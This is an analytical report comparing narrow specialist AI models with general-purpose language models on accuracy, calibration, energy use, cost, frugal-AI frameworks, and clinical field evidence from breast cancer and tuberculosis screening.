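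One active dispute is over AI tools that answer doctors' questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two such tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items, and the general models scored higher. General models also scored higher in the version published in *Nature Medicine*, which used the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

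In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer said the study had "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, but allowed that its main observation might be roughly right. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the study caused heated debate and that few independent evaluations exist of either kind of tool.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which system had written them. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

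| System | Win difference for accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness and the quality of its sources. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark.

However, OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and the main questions came from its own users. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 completed the evaluation. The survey still deserves some trust, because the comparison was blind and Feng and colleagues agreed on the method beforehand and analysed the results independently. They note that the *Nature Medicine* study instead took questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT and had 12 doctors from one institution score each answer separately. Doctors may ask the two kinds of system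 different things, so each study may have favoured the system whose users supplied the questions.

Neither study involves a narrow model. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are built on language models and answer almost any medical question in free text. A specialist product may even contain older models from the same companies as the general models it is compared with. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the product Doctorina with four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctorina's main component runs on o3, an earlier general model from OpenAI. Such comparisons measure what a company can add to a general model with good instructions and sources, which is useful to a buyer but has little bearing on whether narrow AI is accurate.

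Medical images offer a better test, because outlining an organ on a scan is a narrow task with a clear answer. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) plotted the results of a competition in this task against the memory each model needed. About one gigabyte was enough to do well, and models that used more gained little. But the plot compares only specialist models, and published comparisons between them and the frontier models of 2026 on the same scans are hard to find.

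### Weather, proteins and chess

Chatbots hardly compete with narrow models in weather forecasting or protein-structure prediction, because the inputs and outputs are not language. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, has about 37 million parameters and was trained on roughly four decades of weather records. In 2023, it beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast lead time. AlphaFold 2 won a blind protein-structure prediction competition in 2020, and its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

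In both cases, the main alternative to the narrow model was a physical simulation or an experiment, and there seems to be no published comparison of either narrow model with a frontier language model from 2026. A general-purpose agent can run GraphCast or AlphaFold 2 and explain the output, but the accuracy comes from the narrow model.

Chess allows a direct comparison because a language model can write down moves. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) contrasts Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer and plays better than any human, with chatbots that made illegal moves within a few turns. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, whereas the chatbots were only trained on text about many games. Rosenblat relies on videos of such games rather than a measured test and doesn't identify a 2026 model, so current models may well make fewer illegal moves, but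 they would have to improve enormously to compete with Stockfish.

### What favours each side

The number of labelled examples matters most in whether a specialist outperforms a generalist, because the specialist has to learn the task from them, while the generalist already has some relevant ability. Suppose a specialist trained on n examples has an error rate of 5% + 1/√n, and a prompted general model has an error rate of 8% whatever n is. (These numbers are invented, but error usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly.) The specialist is wrong 15% of the time with 100 examples and 6% of the time with 10,000, and it becomes more accurate than the general model at about 1,100.

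Results on tabular data fit this pattern well. Pretrained tabular models do best on small tables, where prior knowledge helps most, and models trained on a single table do best when it has more than 100,000 rows.

Specialist models also benefit from stable inputs. Photographs from one production line show nearly the same scene every day, so the training examples for a model that sorts them cover most of the inputs it will receive. Customers' emails vary much more, with spelling mistakes, irony, new products and other languages, and a general model's training data covers more of that variety.

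Narrow models benefit when a task's answers take a fixed form, because they can be trained directly to produce it. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* argues that the capacity of large models is mostly irrelevant to sorting text into well-defined categories, but useful for tasks that need broad knowledge or several steps of reasoning. A doctor asking about a rare drug interaction, for example, wants a model trained on the medical literature, and the answer can't be picked from a fixed set of labels.

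Rosenblat reports that Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla thinks a general model makes sense early in a project, when a company is still working out what it needs. Once the task is clear, the company can move to smaller models, as Belcak and colleagues describe.

### Does scale decide the matter?

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argue that scale alone does not guarantee good performance and is not always needed for it. Performance varies about as much among models of the same size as between models of different sizes, so design, data and training method must also matter. On many tasks, performance stops improving once models reach a certain size. The researchers estimate that finding objects in a photograph takes a model of about 0.7 gigabytes, while labelling every part of the scene takes one of up to 3 gigabytes.

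They also collect examples from applied research. In one epilepsy study, a simple statistical formula matched boosted trees and deep neural networks at predicting whether surgery would stop a patient's seizures. In another project, a robot used a vision network of only 11 million parameters to learn household jobs such as serving dishes. Where data are scarce, as they often are in medicine, a large model can memorize the few examples and do worse on new patients.

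The opposing view goes back to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually perform best, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Applied to today's products, his argument suggests that the best system in most fields will be a general one, and that effort spent on specialized models is wasted once the next frontier model appears. BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 are good examples in support of this view.

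Varoquaux and colleagues reply that large models have improved mainly because companies spend more on them. They estimate that the largest models double in size every five months, while the price of memory has hardly changed in a decade. This is a fair objection to Sutton's reason, but it doesn't refute his prediction, because a buyer who wants the most accurate system may not care who paid for the computing.

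Many developers choose general models. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, wrote in the newsletter *Compact Vision-Language with Open Weights, Faster Learning, Diffusion in Few Steps* that most applications his teams build "do not use any fine-tuning at all", although fine-tuning is critical for a small minority. This suggests that general models are often good enough and easy to maintain, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned models would have been less accurate.

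Varoquaux and colleagues used tabular data as an example of a field where boosted trees beat neural networks, but that is no longer true for smaller tables. Varoquaux helped to change this as one of the developers of TabICLv2, a pretrained model that came first on 19% of the datasets in *Beyond IID*. His *2025 highlights* (Varoquaux, 2026) singles out tabular learning as an area of progress. TabICLv2 and TabPFN are tiny compared with a frontier model, so their success suggests that broad training can improve accuracy without great size, a possibility that both slogans leave out.

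The claim that general systems are best in most fields probably holds for open questions but not for fixed tasks with enough examples. In tests by Šuppa and Kopčan, a general model was the best starting point, but the most accurate finished classifier was specialised. Drawing on work by Varoquaux and colleagues, Ravindran and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing every large model with a simpler one before adopting it.

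### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure for safety

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 radiology reports, of which 50 are urgent. Model A misses 20 urgent reports and raises 10 false alarms, so it is right 97% of the time. Model B misses 2 urgent reports and raises 58 false alarms, so it is right 94% of the time. If missing an urgent report does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is

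A: 20 × 50 + 10 = 1,010

B: 2 × 50 + 58 = 158

The less accurate model causes less than a sixth as much harm as the more accurate one, so the hospital should decide which errors it considers most harmful and count those separately.

Models with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, GPT-5.6 Sol too often labelled clear questions ambiguous, while GPT-4o too often labelled ambiguous questions clear. The first mistake annoys users with unnecessary questions. The second leads to confident answers to questions the user didn't ask, which would usually be worse in a clinic. The fine-tuned models were more balanced, which the paper attributes to training on clear questions that looked ambiguous.

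Rare, serious errors may not appear in a comparison. If a clinical tool gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers, a 620-question test has a 46% chance of including at least one such answer. Feng and colleagues asked doctors which answer was more accurate or useful, not how much harm the worse one could do, so doctors could prefer a tool's answers by a wide margin even if it gave the most dangerous advice.

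### Knowing when it may be wrong

The hospital should also compare calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 1,000 cases, about 900 of them are right. Calibration matters for safety because it allows a model to handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the others to a radiologist. This fails if the model also assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

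Šuppa and Kopčan tried such a division with Jev. When Jev answered every case, it was less accurate than the original model on six of the 13 test sets they used for this. On three of these six, it usually reached the original model's accuracy once it could skip low-confidence cases, and it still answered between 41% and 87% of all cases. A weaker model with well-calibrated probabilities can therefore be safe to use for part of a job.

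They also found an example of what bad probabilities can do. One of the original papers used a method called conformal prediction on customers' requests. It produces a list of possible meanings for each request, rather than one guess, and the list should include the right meaning at least 99% of the time. The method uses labelled requests to set a cut-off, which is a probability that the right meaning reaches in at least 99% of them. For a new request, it lists every meaning whose probability reaches the cut-off.

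Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. On one test set, it gave the right meaning a probability of exactly zero in 1.8% of the labelled requests. To include the right meaning for 99% of the requests, the cut-off had to be zero, so every list contained every possible meaning and was useless. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem, since Jev's first guess was right 92.6% of the time on the same test set. A rival model that doesn't round in this way narrowed 84.9% of requests to a single meaning.

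Specialised models can still be poorly calibrated. *Beyond IID* found that adjusting the predicted probabilities after training usually improved them, and made them worse for only two of its 11 models, TabPFN-2.6 and one neural network. Varoquaux and colleagues think that calibration, measures of uncertainty and the decisions people make with predictions now limit many applications more than a lack of computing power does. Engineers can work on all three with small models.

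### Results on new groups

A model may also do well on average because its test cases resemble its training cases too closely. Suppose a table contains ten visits by each patient, and a developer assigns visits to training and testing at random. Most patients will appear in both sets. The model can then partly recognise patients instead of learning about the disease, and its score will overstate how well it would do in a clinic where every patient is new. A grouped test avoids this by putting all visits by one patient, or all patients from one hospital, in the same set.

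The choice of test can even change which model seems best, so a hospital that relied on random tests could easily buy the wrong one. *Beyond IID* compared model rankings from grouped and random tests on two datasets. The agreement between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other. About a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places in the first dataset and a fifth in the second.

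Distribution shift can come from changed wording as well as from new groups. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?*, the researchers deleted keywords from the posts and retested the models. The F1 score of the best small fine-tuned model fell from 0.831 to 0.702, which suggests that it had relied heavily on those words. It would be more likely to miss a person who describes the same distress in other words.

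On new groups, neural networks trained on a single table did better than the more general pretrained models until TabPFN-3.5 caught up on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Specialists therefore don't always do worse on new groups, even though they learn from fewer kinds of data. A buyer can't tell from the type of model which will do better, so a hospital choosing between a specialist and a general model should ask both suppliers for results, including the number of missed urgent cases, from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data.

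## What does frugal AI ask developers to do, and what does it save?

Ravindran and colleagues trace the main idea of frugal AI to frugal engineering, a discipline that Indian firms developed to make good products at very low cost. A frugal engineer first asks which parts of a product's specification users need, drops the others, and then looks for the cheapest way to meet those that remain. An engineer who only wants to make the product more efficient keeps the whole specification and looks for cheaper ways to meet it.

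Concern about energy use led AI researchers to a similar position. Supporters of "Green AI" objected that the field rewarded accuracy even when it took huge amounts of computing, and they wanted people to measure and reduce the computing they used. In its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, UNESCO called on member states to ensure that people who build and use AI favour methods that are economical with data, energy and other resources.

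In international development, frugal AI often means running small language models on local hardware. *Why the Future of Generative AI is Local and Specialized* (Postelnicu, 2026) recommends this for places with poor internet connections and organisations with confidential data. The World Bank promotes a similar idea under the name "small AI".

### The French specification

France turned the idea into a written procedure called AFNOR SPEC 2314, named after the French standards body. Ecolab, an innovation unit in the environment ministry, led the project. More than a hundred people from companies, universities, government and other organisations contributed between January and June 2024. The full text, *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, warns that it represents only this group's agreement and is not a French standard.

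AFNOR distinguishes frugality from efficiency. An efficient system does a given job with fewer resources per use. A frugal service reduces the total, if necessary by settling for a result that is merely good enough. To count as frugal, a service must meet three conditions:

- Its developers have shown that the job needs AI rather than a less resource-hungry solution.
- The producer, provider and customer all follow good practices for reducing its environmental impact.
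- They have questioned the need for the service beforehand, and aim to keep its use within planetary boundaries (limits on pressures such as climate change and freshwater use).

AFNOR also gives a formula for the environmental cost of running an AI system for a year:

cost = ax + b + cy

Here *a* is the cost of one query, *x* is the number of queries, *b* is the cost of the original training plus other fixed costs, *c* is the cost of retraining the model once, and *y* is the number of retrainings. Developers have to include failed training runs. A company that wants to advertise a service as frugal should also publish the practices it followed and the harmful side effects it expects, according to Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), an English summary.

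The specification covers only the environment. AFNOR deliberately left out social and ethical questions, referred readers elsewhere for security, and took no position on whether a particular service is useful, so a face recognition system could in principle meet all three conditions.

### Five steps from Madras

The framework from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, dated November 2026, covers more. Ravindran and colleagues combine limits on resources with a performance requirement and rules for governance. Suppose an Indian state wants to send citizens' complaints to the right department. The framework would have its engineers do five things:

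1. Fix the requirement before choosing a model. For example, at least 90% of complaints must reach the right department.
2. Ask whether the job needs AI. A form on which people choose the department themselves might be enough.
3. Choose the smallest sufficient model. The engineers start with rules or a simple classifier, and move to something larger only if tests show that they must.
4. Keep a verified margin above the requirement, so that the system still works when conditions get a little worse.
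5. Cap the total resources that the service may use, as well as the amount per complaint.

The margin matters for safety because choosing the smallest sufficient model removes spare capacity. Ravindran and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be. If the state chooses two percentage points, the model must be right at least 92% of the time. A model that gets 930 of 1,000 test complaints right scores 93%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 91.4%, so the engineers haven't verified the margin. With the same score on 4,000 complaints, the lowest plausible accuracy rises to 92.2%, which is enough to verify it.

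Trying one model after another until one passes also makes it more likely that a weak model will pass by luck. If ten models are all slightly too weak and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The engineers should test the model that passes again on complaints they haven't used to train or test any of the models.

### Levers and checklist

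Ravindran and colleagues apply frugality to data, compute, the model and operations. They list seven "levers" for saving resources, some of which also improve or reduce safety.

| Lever | Example | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Data foundation | Remove duplicates and check that no test examples are in the training data | Good: test scores become more honest |
| Architecture choice | Choose a type of network that suits the input | Depends on the type |
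| Training efficiency | Make each training step faster | Little; mainly cost |
| Compression | Prune the model or round its weights | Can be bad: the model may lose refusals or rare skills |
| Adaptation | Fine-tune an existing model for a language or task | Mixed: accuracy may rise, but old abilities remain |
| Retrieval grounding | Give the model relevant documents with each question | Mostly good: users can check its sources, but a document may contain hidden instructions |
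| Serving and silicon | Process queries in groups on suitable chips | Little; mainly cost |

Before an organisation puts a frugal system into service, it should be able to tick off seven points:

1. AI does the job materially better than a rule, a guideline or a form.
2. The team wrote down its limits on power, bandwidth, devices, money and carbon, along with any legal limits, before it chose a model.
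3. The team can show why a smaller or simpler model would not do.
4. The team has tested the system with the connections, devices and languages that its users have.
5. The team logs computing, energy and money per useful result, along with accuracy.
6. The team has checked the total cost of ownership, and which country's laws apply to the data, before expanding the service.
7. The system has documentation, audits, a fallback without AI, and human oversight where decisions have serious consequences.

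Testing in real conditions and keeping a human in charge improve safety the most. Asking whether the job needs AI also helps, because a form used instead can't invent text or misread a scan, although people can still make mistakes when filling it in. Checking where the data will be held protects privacy. Logging energy use and calculating the cost of ownership save money but don't make individual answers safer. Insisting on a smaller model also saves money, but it makes answers safer only if the model is also narrower or easier to inspect.

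In one of the framework's examples, a farmer wants to know what is wrong with a crop. A decision tree makes the diagnosis from soil data, and a small language model explains it in Tamil. The language model's influence is limited because it doesn't choose the diagnosis. It could still mistranslate a pesticide dose, so the developers would have to test the explanation as well as the diagnosis.

### How much energy does a narrow model save?

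In the first systematic comparison, *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) measured the energy that 88 models used on ten kinds of task. Models built for one task used an average of 0.002 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to classify 1,000 texts, 0.049 kWh to summarise 1,000 texts and 2.9 kWh to generate 1,000 images. Charging a smartphone takes about 0.022 kWh.

They also compared specialised models with multi-purpose ones. A specialised model for judging whether a text is positive or negative emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 texts. BLOOMz-7B, a multi-purpose model with seven billion parameters, emitted an average of 4.67 grams, about 15 times as much. The relative gap was smaller for summaries, where specialised models emitted 4 to 10 grams and multi-purpose models 20 to 30.

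Much of this difference comes from size rather than scope, but even the two smallest multi-purpose models, with 222 million and 559 million parameters, emitted more than three times as much as a specialised question-answering model. Luccioni and colleagues explain that a narrow classifier only scores a few labels, while a multi-purpose model generates its answer from a whole vocabulary.

These figures are now old. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) calls energy per token "a useful but moving target" because efficiency has improved so quickly. Outsiders also can't measure the frontier models of 2026 in the same way, because those models run on their developers' hardware.

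In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) tested a task that a government office might have, sorting public comments by topic. They used 378 comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste, each labelled with one of 14 topics. The researchers, who work for the German Environment Agency, trained simple classifiers on half of the comments and tested them on the other half. They gave 11 language models instructions but no examples.

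The most accurate model was a simple linear classifier that works on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). It also used less energy than any of the language models. Models that reason at length before answering used the most energy and were less accurate than the ordinary language models.

On each of four public datasets, however, at least one language model was more accurate than the best simple classifier. On news articles, the language model was 88% accurate and the simple classifier 83%. The language model used 34.15 watt-hours for 200 articles, about 16,000 times the simple classifier's 0.0021. Zschache and Hartwig suspect that some of the language models were trained on these public texts, which would exaggerate their accuracy.

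The amounts of electricity are small, despite the ratio of 16,000. To label a million articles, the language model would need about 171 kWh, which costs $34 at an assumed price of 20 cents per kWh. It would label about 50,000 more articles correctly. Saving electricity is therefore a poor reason on its own to accept more mistakes, at least for an office with a moderate number of texts, though the hardware is a larger expense.

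The ratio is also approximate. The researchers had to estimate the energy ordinary processors used, and their software took readings only every 15 seconds, even though the simple classifiers finish very quickly. The researchers think this probably made the simple classifiers look less efficient than they are. They didn't count the energy used to train any of the models.

### What if everyone chose smaller models?

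*Small is Sufficient* (Da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of choosing smaller models worldwide. For each common task, it compares the highest-scoring model with a smaller one that scored nearly as well. The table gives some of the results. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Score of best model | Score of smaller model | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
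| Translation | 32.1 | 32.0 | 75% |
| Writing program code | 55.8 | 55.1 | 64% |
| Outlining objects in images | 62.9 | 60.8 | 61% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 22.3 | 18.2 | 36% |
| Generating images | 1,123 | 1,056 | 18% |

On average across all tasks, weighted by use, the smaller models needed 65.8% less energy and scored 3.9% lower. Savings were largest for well-studied tasks such as speech recognition, where developers have had time to make good small models.

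Most people don't use the best model to begin with, so the realistic saving is smaller. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimate it at 27.8% of the energy used to run AI, or 31.9 terawatt-hours in 2025. If everyone switched to the highest-scoring models instead, energy use would rise by 111%.

The estimate depends on rough data. The researchers judged a model's popularity mainly by its downloads, which are a poor measure of how often people run it, and estimated the energy use of many models from their size. Average performance would rise by 4%, because many people use old models that are both larger and worse than newer ones. Some of the saving would therefore come from replacing outdated models rather than from accepting less capable ones.

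The researchers chose a version of Whisper as the smaller model for speech recognition. A saving calculated from average scores doesn't account for the sentences this model invents.

### When does a small model pay for itself?

The figures in this example are invented. A company pays $20,000 to label data and train a small model, which then costs $0.0001 per item. A general-purpose model needs no such investment but costs $0.002 per item. The small model pays for itself after N items, where

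20,000 + 0.0001N = 0.002N

N = 20,000 / 0.0019 ≈ 10.5 million

A company that processes a million items a day would reach this point in 11 days. One that processes 100,000 items a month would need almost nine years, and would probably have replaced the model long before then.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If $8,000 of the investment pays for test examples that the company would also need for the general model, the extra cost of the small model is only $12,000, which the company recovers after 6.3 million items. But general models may get cheaper. If their price fell to $0.0005 per item, the company would have to process 50 million items to recover the original investment.

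Retraining can eliminate the small model's cost advantage. If the company processes ten million items a year, the small model saves $19,000 a year in running costs. Retraining it twice a year at $5,000 a time reduces the saving to $9,000, and the company recovers its investment in a little over two years. With four retrainings a year, the company spends $20,000 to save $19,000 and never recovers its investment. A small specialised model is therefore a bad choice for a task that changes often, even if the number of items is large.

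Mistakes can matter more than any of this. If the small model makes one more mistake per 1,000 items than the general model, and each mistake costs $2 to fix, the extra mistakes cost $0.002 per item, which is more than the $0.0019 the small model saves. A small model that makes fewer mistakes may pay for itself within the first few million items.

### Will lower costs lead to more use?

When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the invented example, the cost per item falls to a twentieth, so a company that responded by processing 20 times as many items would have the same running costs as before.

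The worldwide saving of 27.8% is more fragile, because a 39% increase in use would cancel it. Da Silva Barros and colleagues expect the annual saving to grow to 106 terawatt-hours by 2028, because they expect far more use of AI. If the saving is still 27.8% then, AI would use about 275 terawatt-hours in 2028 even after a switch to smaller models, compared with about 115 in 2025 without the switch. Most of this growth would happen with or without the switch, so it would not be a rebound, but efficiency alone would still not reduce total energy use.

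Ravindran and colleagues want every frugal programme to declare an absolute limit on its resource use and report against it. This goes further than the French specification, which only requires developers to describe possible rebound effects in words.

A cap may stop good uses as well as wasteful ones. If a cheap tumour detector lets ten times as many clinics check their scans, total energy use may well rise, but few people would call that a failure. A cap also creates a safety problem if an essential service reaches it before the year ends, so the service would need a reserve or a fallback without AI. Ravindran and colleagues propose a limit on publicly funded programmes, which would not cover private companies.

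### Can a chatbot be frugal?

Gebru doesn't want developers to rebuild ChatGPT with fewer resources, so she had mixed feelings about DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a competitive language model under tight constraints. She thinks constraints encourage innovation, but in this case the result was another large language model.

Postelnicu has the opposite idea of frugality. He recommends small language models for customer service, summaries and many other jobs, and large ones for questions that need wide knowledge. His article lists lower energy use and cost among the advantages of small models but gives no measurements.

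Ravindran and colleagues are somewhere between the two. They would allow a chatbot only for tasks that require generating text. Their requirement to show that the job needs AI would probably rule out many of the chatbots Gebru complains about. It wouldn't satisfy her completely, because a team could define the job as "answer citizens' questions" and then build a small, economical system whose task is still open-ended.

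### Who is left out of the average?

As Ravindran and colleagues accept, an efficient system can be unjust. Suppose 90% of the people who send complaints write in Hindi and 10% in a smaller language. A small model sends 95% of the Hindi complaints to the right department but only 65% of the others. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%

The model meets the state's requirement of 90%, so a team looking for the smallest sufficient model has no reason to try a larger one, even though a larger one might serve speakers of the smaller language much better. To address this, the framework calls for reporting results for each language and group. This works only if the requirement also sets a minimum for each group, because otherwise the team can report the 65% and still pass.

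### Are smaller systems easier to govern?

Ravindran and colleagues claim that smaller, better-scoped systems are easier to govern, but they cite no study to support this. The claim combines scope and size, and the evidence for each is very different.

The claim is well supported when it concerns scope, since a system with a defined task is easier to test. It is also partly true by definition, because deciding what a system may do is a large part of governing it.

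There is much less evidence that small size helps. A small chatbot's task is as open-ended as a large one's, and even transformers of fewer than 80,000 parameters can be hard to verify.

Zschache and Hartwig note that the simplest models' predictions are generally more transparent. If a linear classifier works directly on sequences of letters, an official can see which sequences made it choose a topic. But their most accurate classifier worked on embeddings, each made up of 768 numbers with no obvious meaning. The agency would have to choose between the most accurate model and one that its staff could explain.

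Small size also helps indirectly, because many organisations cannot afford to run their own copy of a large model. If they run their own copy of a small one, they can audit a model that nobody else changes and keep confidential data on site.

However, an organisation that prefers narrow models will need more of them. A ministry that replaces one general-purpose model with 40 specialised ones has 40 test sets to maintain, 40 sets of documents to update and 40 models that may get worse without anyone noticing. Each model is easier to check, but checking all 40 may be no easier than checking the general-purpose one. No one seems to have tested this fairly, by giving the same work to two similar offices, one with a general model and one with a set of narrow models, and comparing how many errors reached the public and how long each office took to find and fix them.

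## How have narrow models done in practice?

The best field evidence for narrow AI comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which included more than 100,000 women. The evidence for other systems is weaker, and for some it is mostly the developers' own figures. Two narrow models that failed in American health care are equally instructive, because independent researchers worked out why they failed.

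### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial tested whether software called Transpara could take over some of this work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas, but it never cleared a woman on its own.

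Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. They then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table combines the final results in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) with the case counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

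| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

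The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening doesn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore succeeded, though the upper end of the confidence interval is close to the limit of 1.20. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer, which published the journal's press release, nevertheless announced a 12% reduction. The AI group had 11 fewer women with interval cancers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

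The increase in cancers found at screening is much more certain, but it may not all have benefited the women. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and finding them, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never. Of the 41 additional cancers in the interim results of Lang (2023), 22 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and only some cancers of this kind become dangerous.

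Overdiagnosis also raises the measured sensitivity, because every harmless cancer counts as a successful detection. If 30 of the cancers in the AI group were harmless, the sensitivity for the rest would be 308 out of 390, or 79.0%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

Computer-aided detection for mammograms, an older narrow product, had a clear task and official approval but did badly in practice. American clinics began using it in the late 1990s, and it became routine before anyone had good evidence that it helped. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared results for about 324,000 women and found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

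MASAI tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one country, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Many Swedish regions have already introduced AI-supported screening, but the head of the trial, Kristina Lång, wants them to keep monitoring it because its effects may differ between programmes and over time. England started a trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the English trial should include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

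### What happens to the doctors?

Software can also improve or worsen doctors' performance. Sánchez describes a trial, with 685 patients, of software that flags possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

But another study found that after doctors had got used to the software, their adenoma detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. In other experiments, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the software made a wrong suggestion, and training in AI did not fully protect them. A human check therefore protects less than it seems to if the person tends to agree with the software.

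Some narrow systems work without a specialist reviewing their results at the clinic. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, one such system, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the damage and 90.7% of those who didn't.

Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors with clearly bounded detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The evidence on diagnosis is thin. Sánchez found only one randomised trial, and it tested GPT-4, which is now an old model. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The general model was good at the task, but the doctors made little use of it.

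### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have too few radiologists to read chest X-rays. Software can give each X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold then give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which is used to diagnose the disease.

The World Health Organization has recommended this software as an alternative to human readers since 2021. MLW's *Study Shows Robust Digital X-Ray Equipment Can Help in Diagnosing Pulmonary TB* reports that the experts who wrote the recommendation saw results from a randomised trial in Malawi, where X-ray software and HIV testing together made diagnosis faster and more complete.

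AI products that detect tuberculosis on X-rays differ greatly in accuracy. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on X-rays from 3,901 people with a persistent cough in seven countries. With each product's threshold set to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases, the best correctly cleared 73.5% of people without the disease and the worst cleared 30.9%. The rest of the people without the disease would be sent for an unnecessary laboratory test. Only three of the seven products met the target of clearing at least 70%.

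The right threshold also depends on who is screened. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people screened in and around Kampala, Uganda, many of them passers-by without symptoms. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) covers 238 patients at a clinic for advanced HIV disease in Maputo, Mozambique. The two studies used different versions of qXR, for which the maker's default threshold is 0.5.

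| Place | Threshold | Tuberculosis cases caught | People without tuberculosis cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala area | 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| Kampala area | 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% |
| Maputo HIV clinic | 0.5 | 50% | 92% |

In Maputo, the software missed 58 of 116 tuberculosis cases. Advanced HIV often makes tuberculosis look unusual on an X-ray, or makes the X-ray look normal. Ruano Camps and colleagues suspect that the software had learned mainly from other kinds of patients. Mozambique's tuberculosis programme had adopted the default score threshold until it could calibrate one locally. The clinic's doctors looked at the X-rays themselves and didn't base decisions on the score.

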